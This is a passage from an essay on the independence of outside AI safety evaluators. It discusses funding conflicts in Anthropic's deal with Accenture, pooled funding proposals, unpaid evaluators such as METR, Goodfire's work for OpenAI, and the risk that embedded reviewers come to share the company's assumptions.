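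Commercial ties are clearest in Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may profit when customers trust the models it evaluates. This arrangement appears not to meet Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend on the company financially.

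Under pooled funding, labs would contribute to a common fund, and someone other than the labs would choose and pay the evaluators. This would work more like NASA's central budget for software reviews. For now, organisations such as METR and Transluce avoid part of the conflict of interest by refusing payment, but a system that relies on unpaid evaluators may struggle to grow.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to that of a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer still gives it a reason to please OpenAI.

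Evaluators who spend months in a company's office may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Familiarity with the code's author helped reviewers in the Chromium OS study, but software reviewers can usually point to the faulty code. METR's staff had to interpret ambiguous evidence about Anthropic's research, often with help from the people who had produced it, and their readers could not see most of the important evidence. A second team that had not worked in the office could read the same confidential files and reach its own estimate before seeing METR's.
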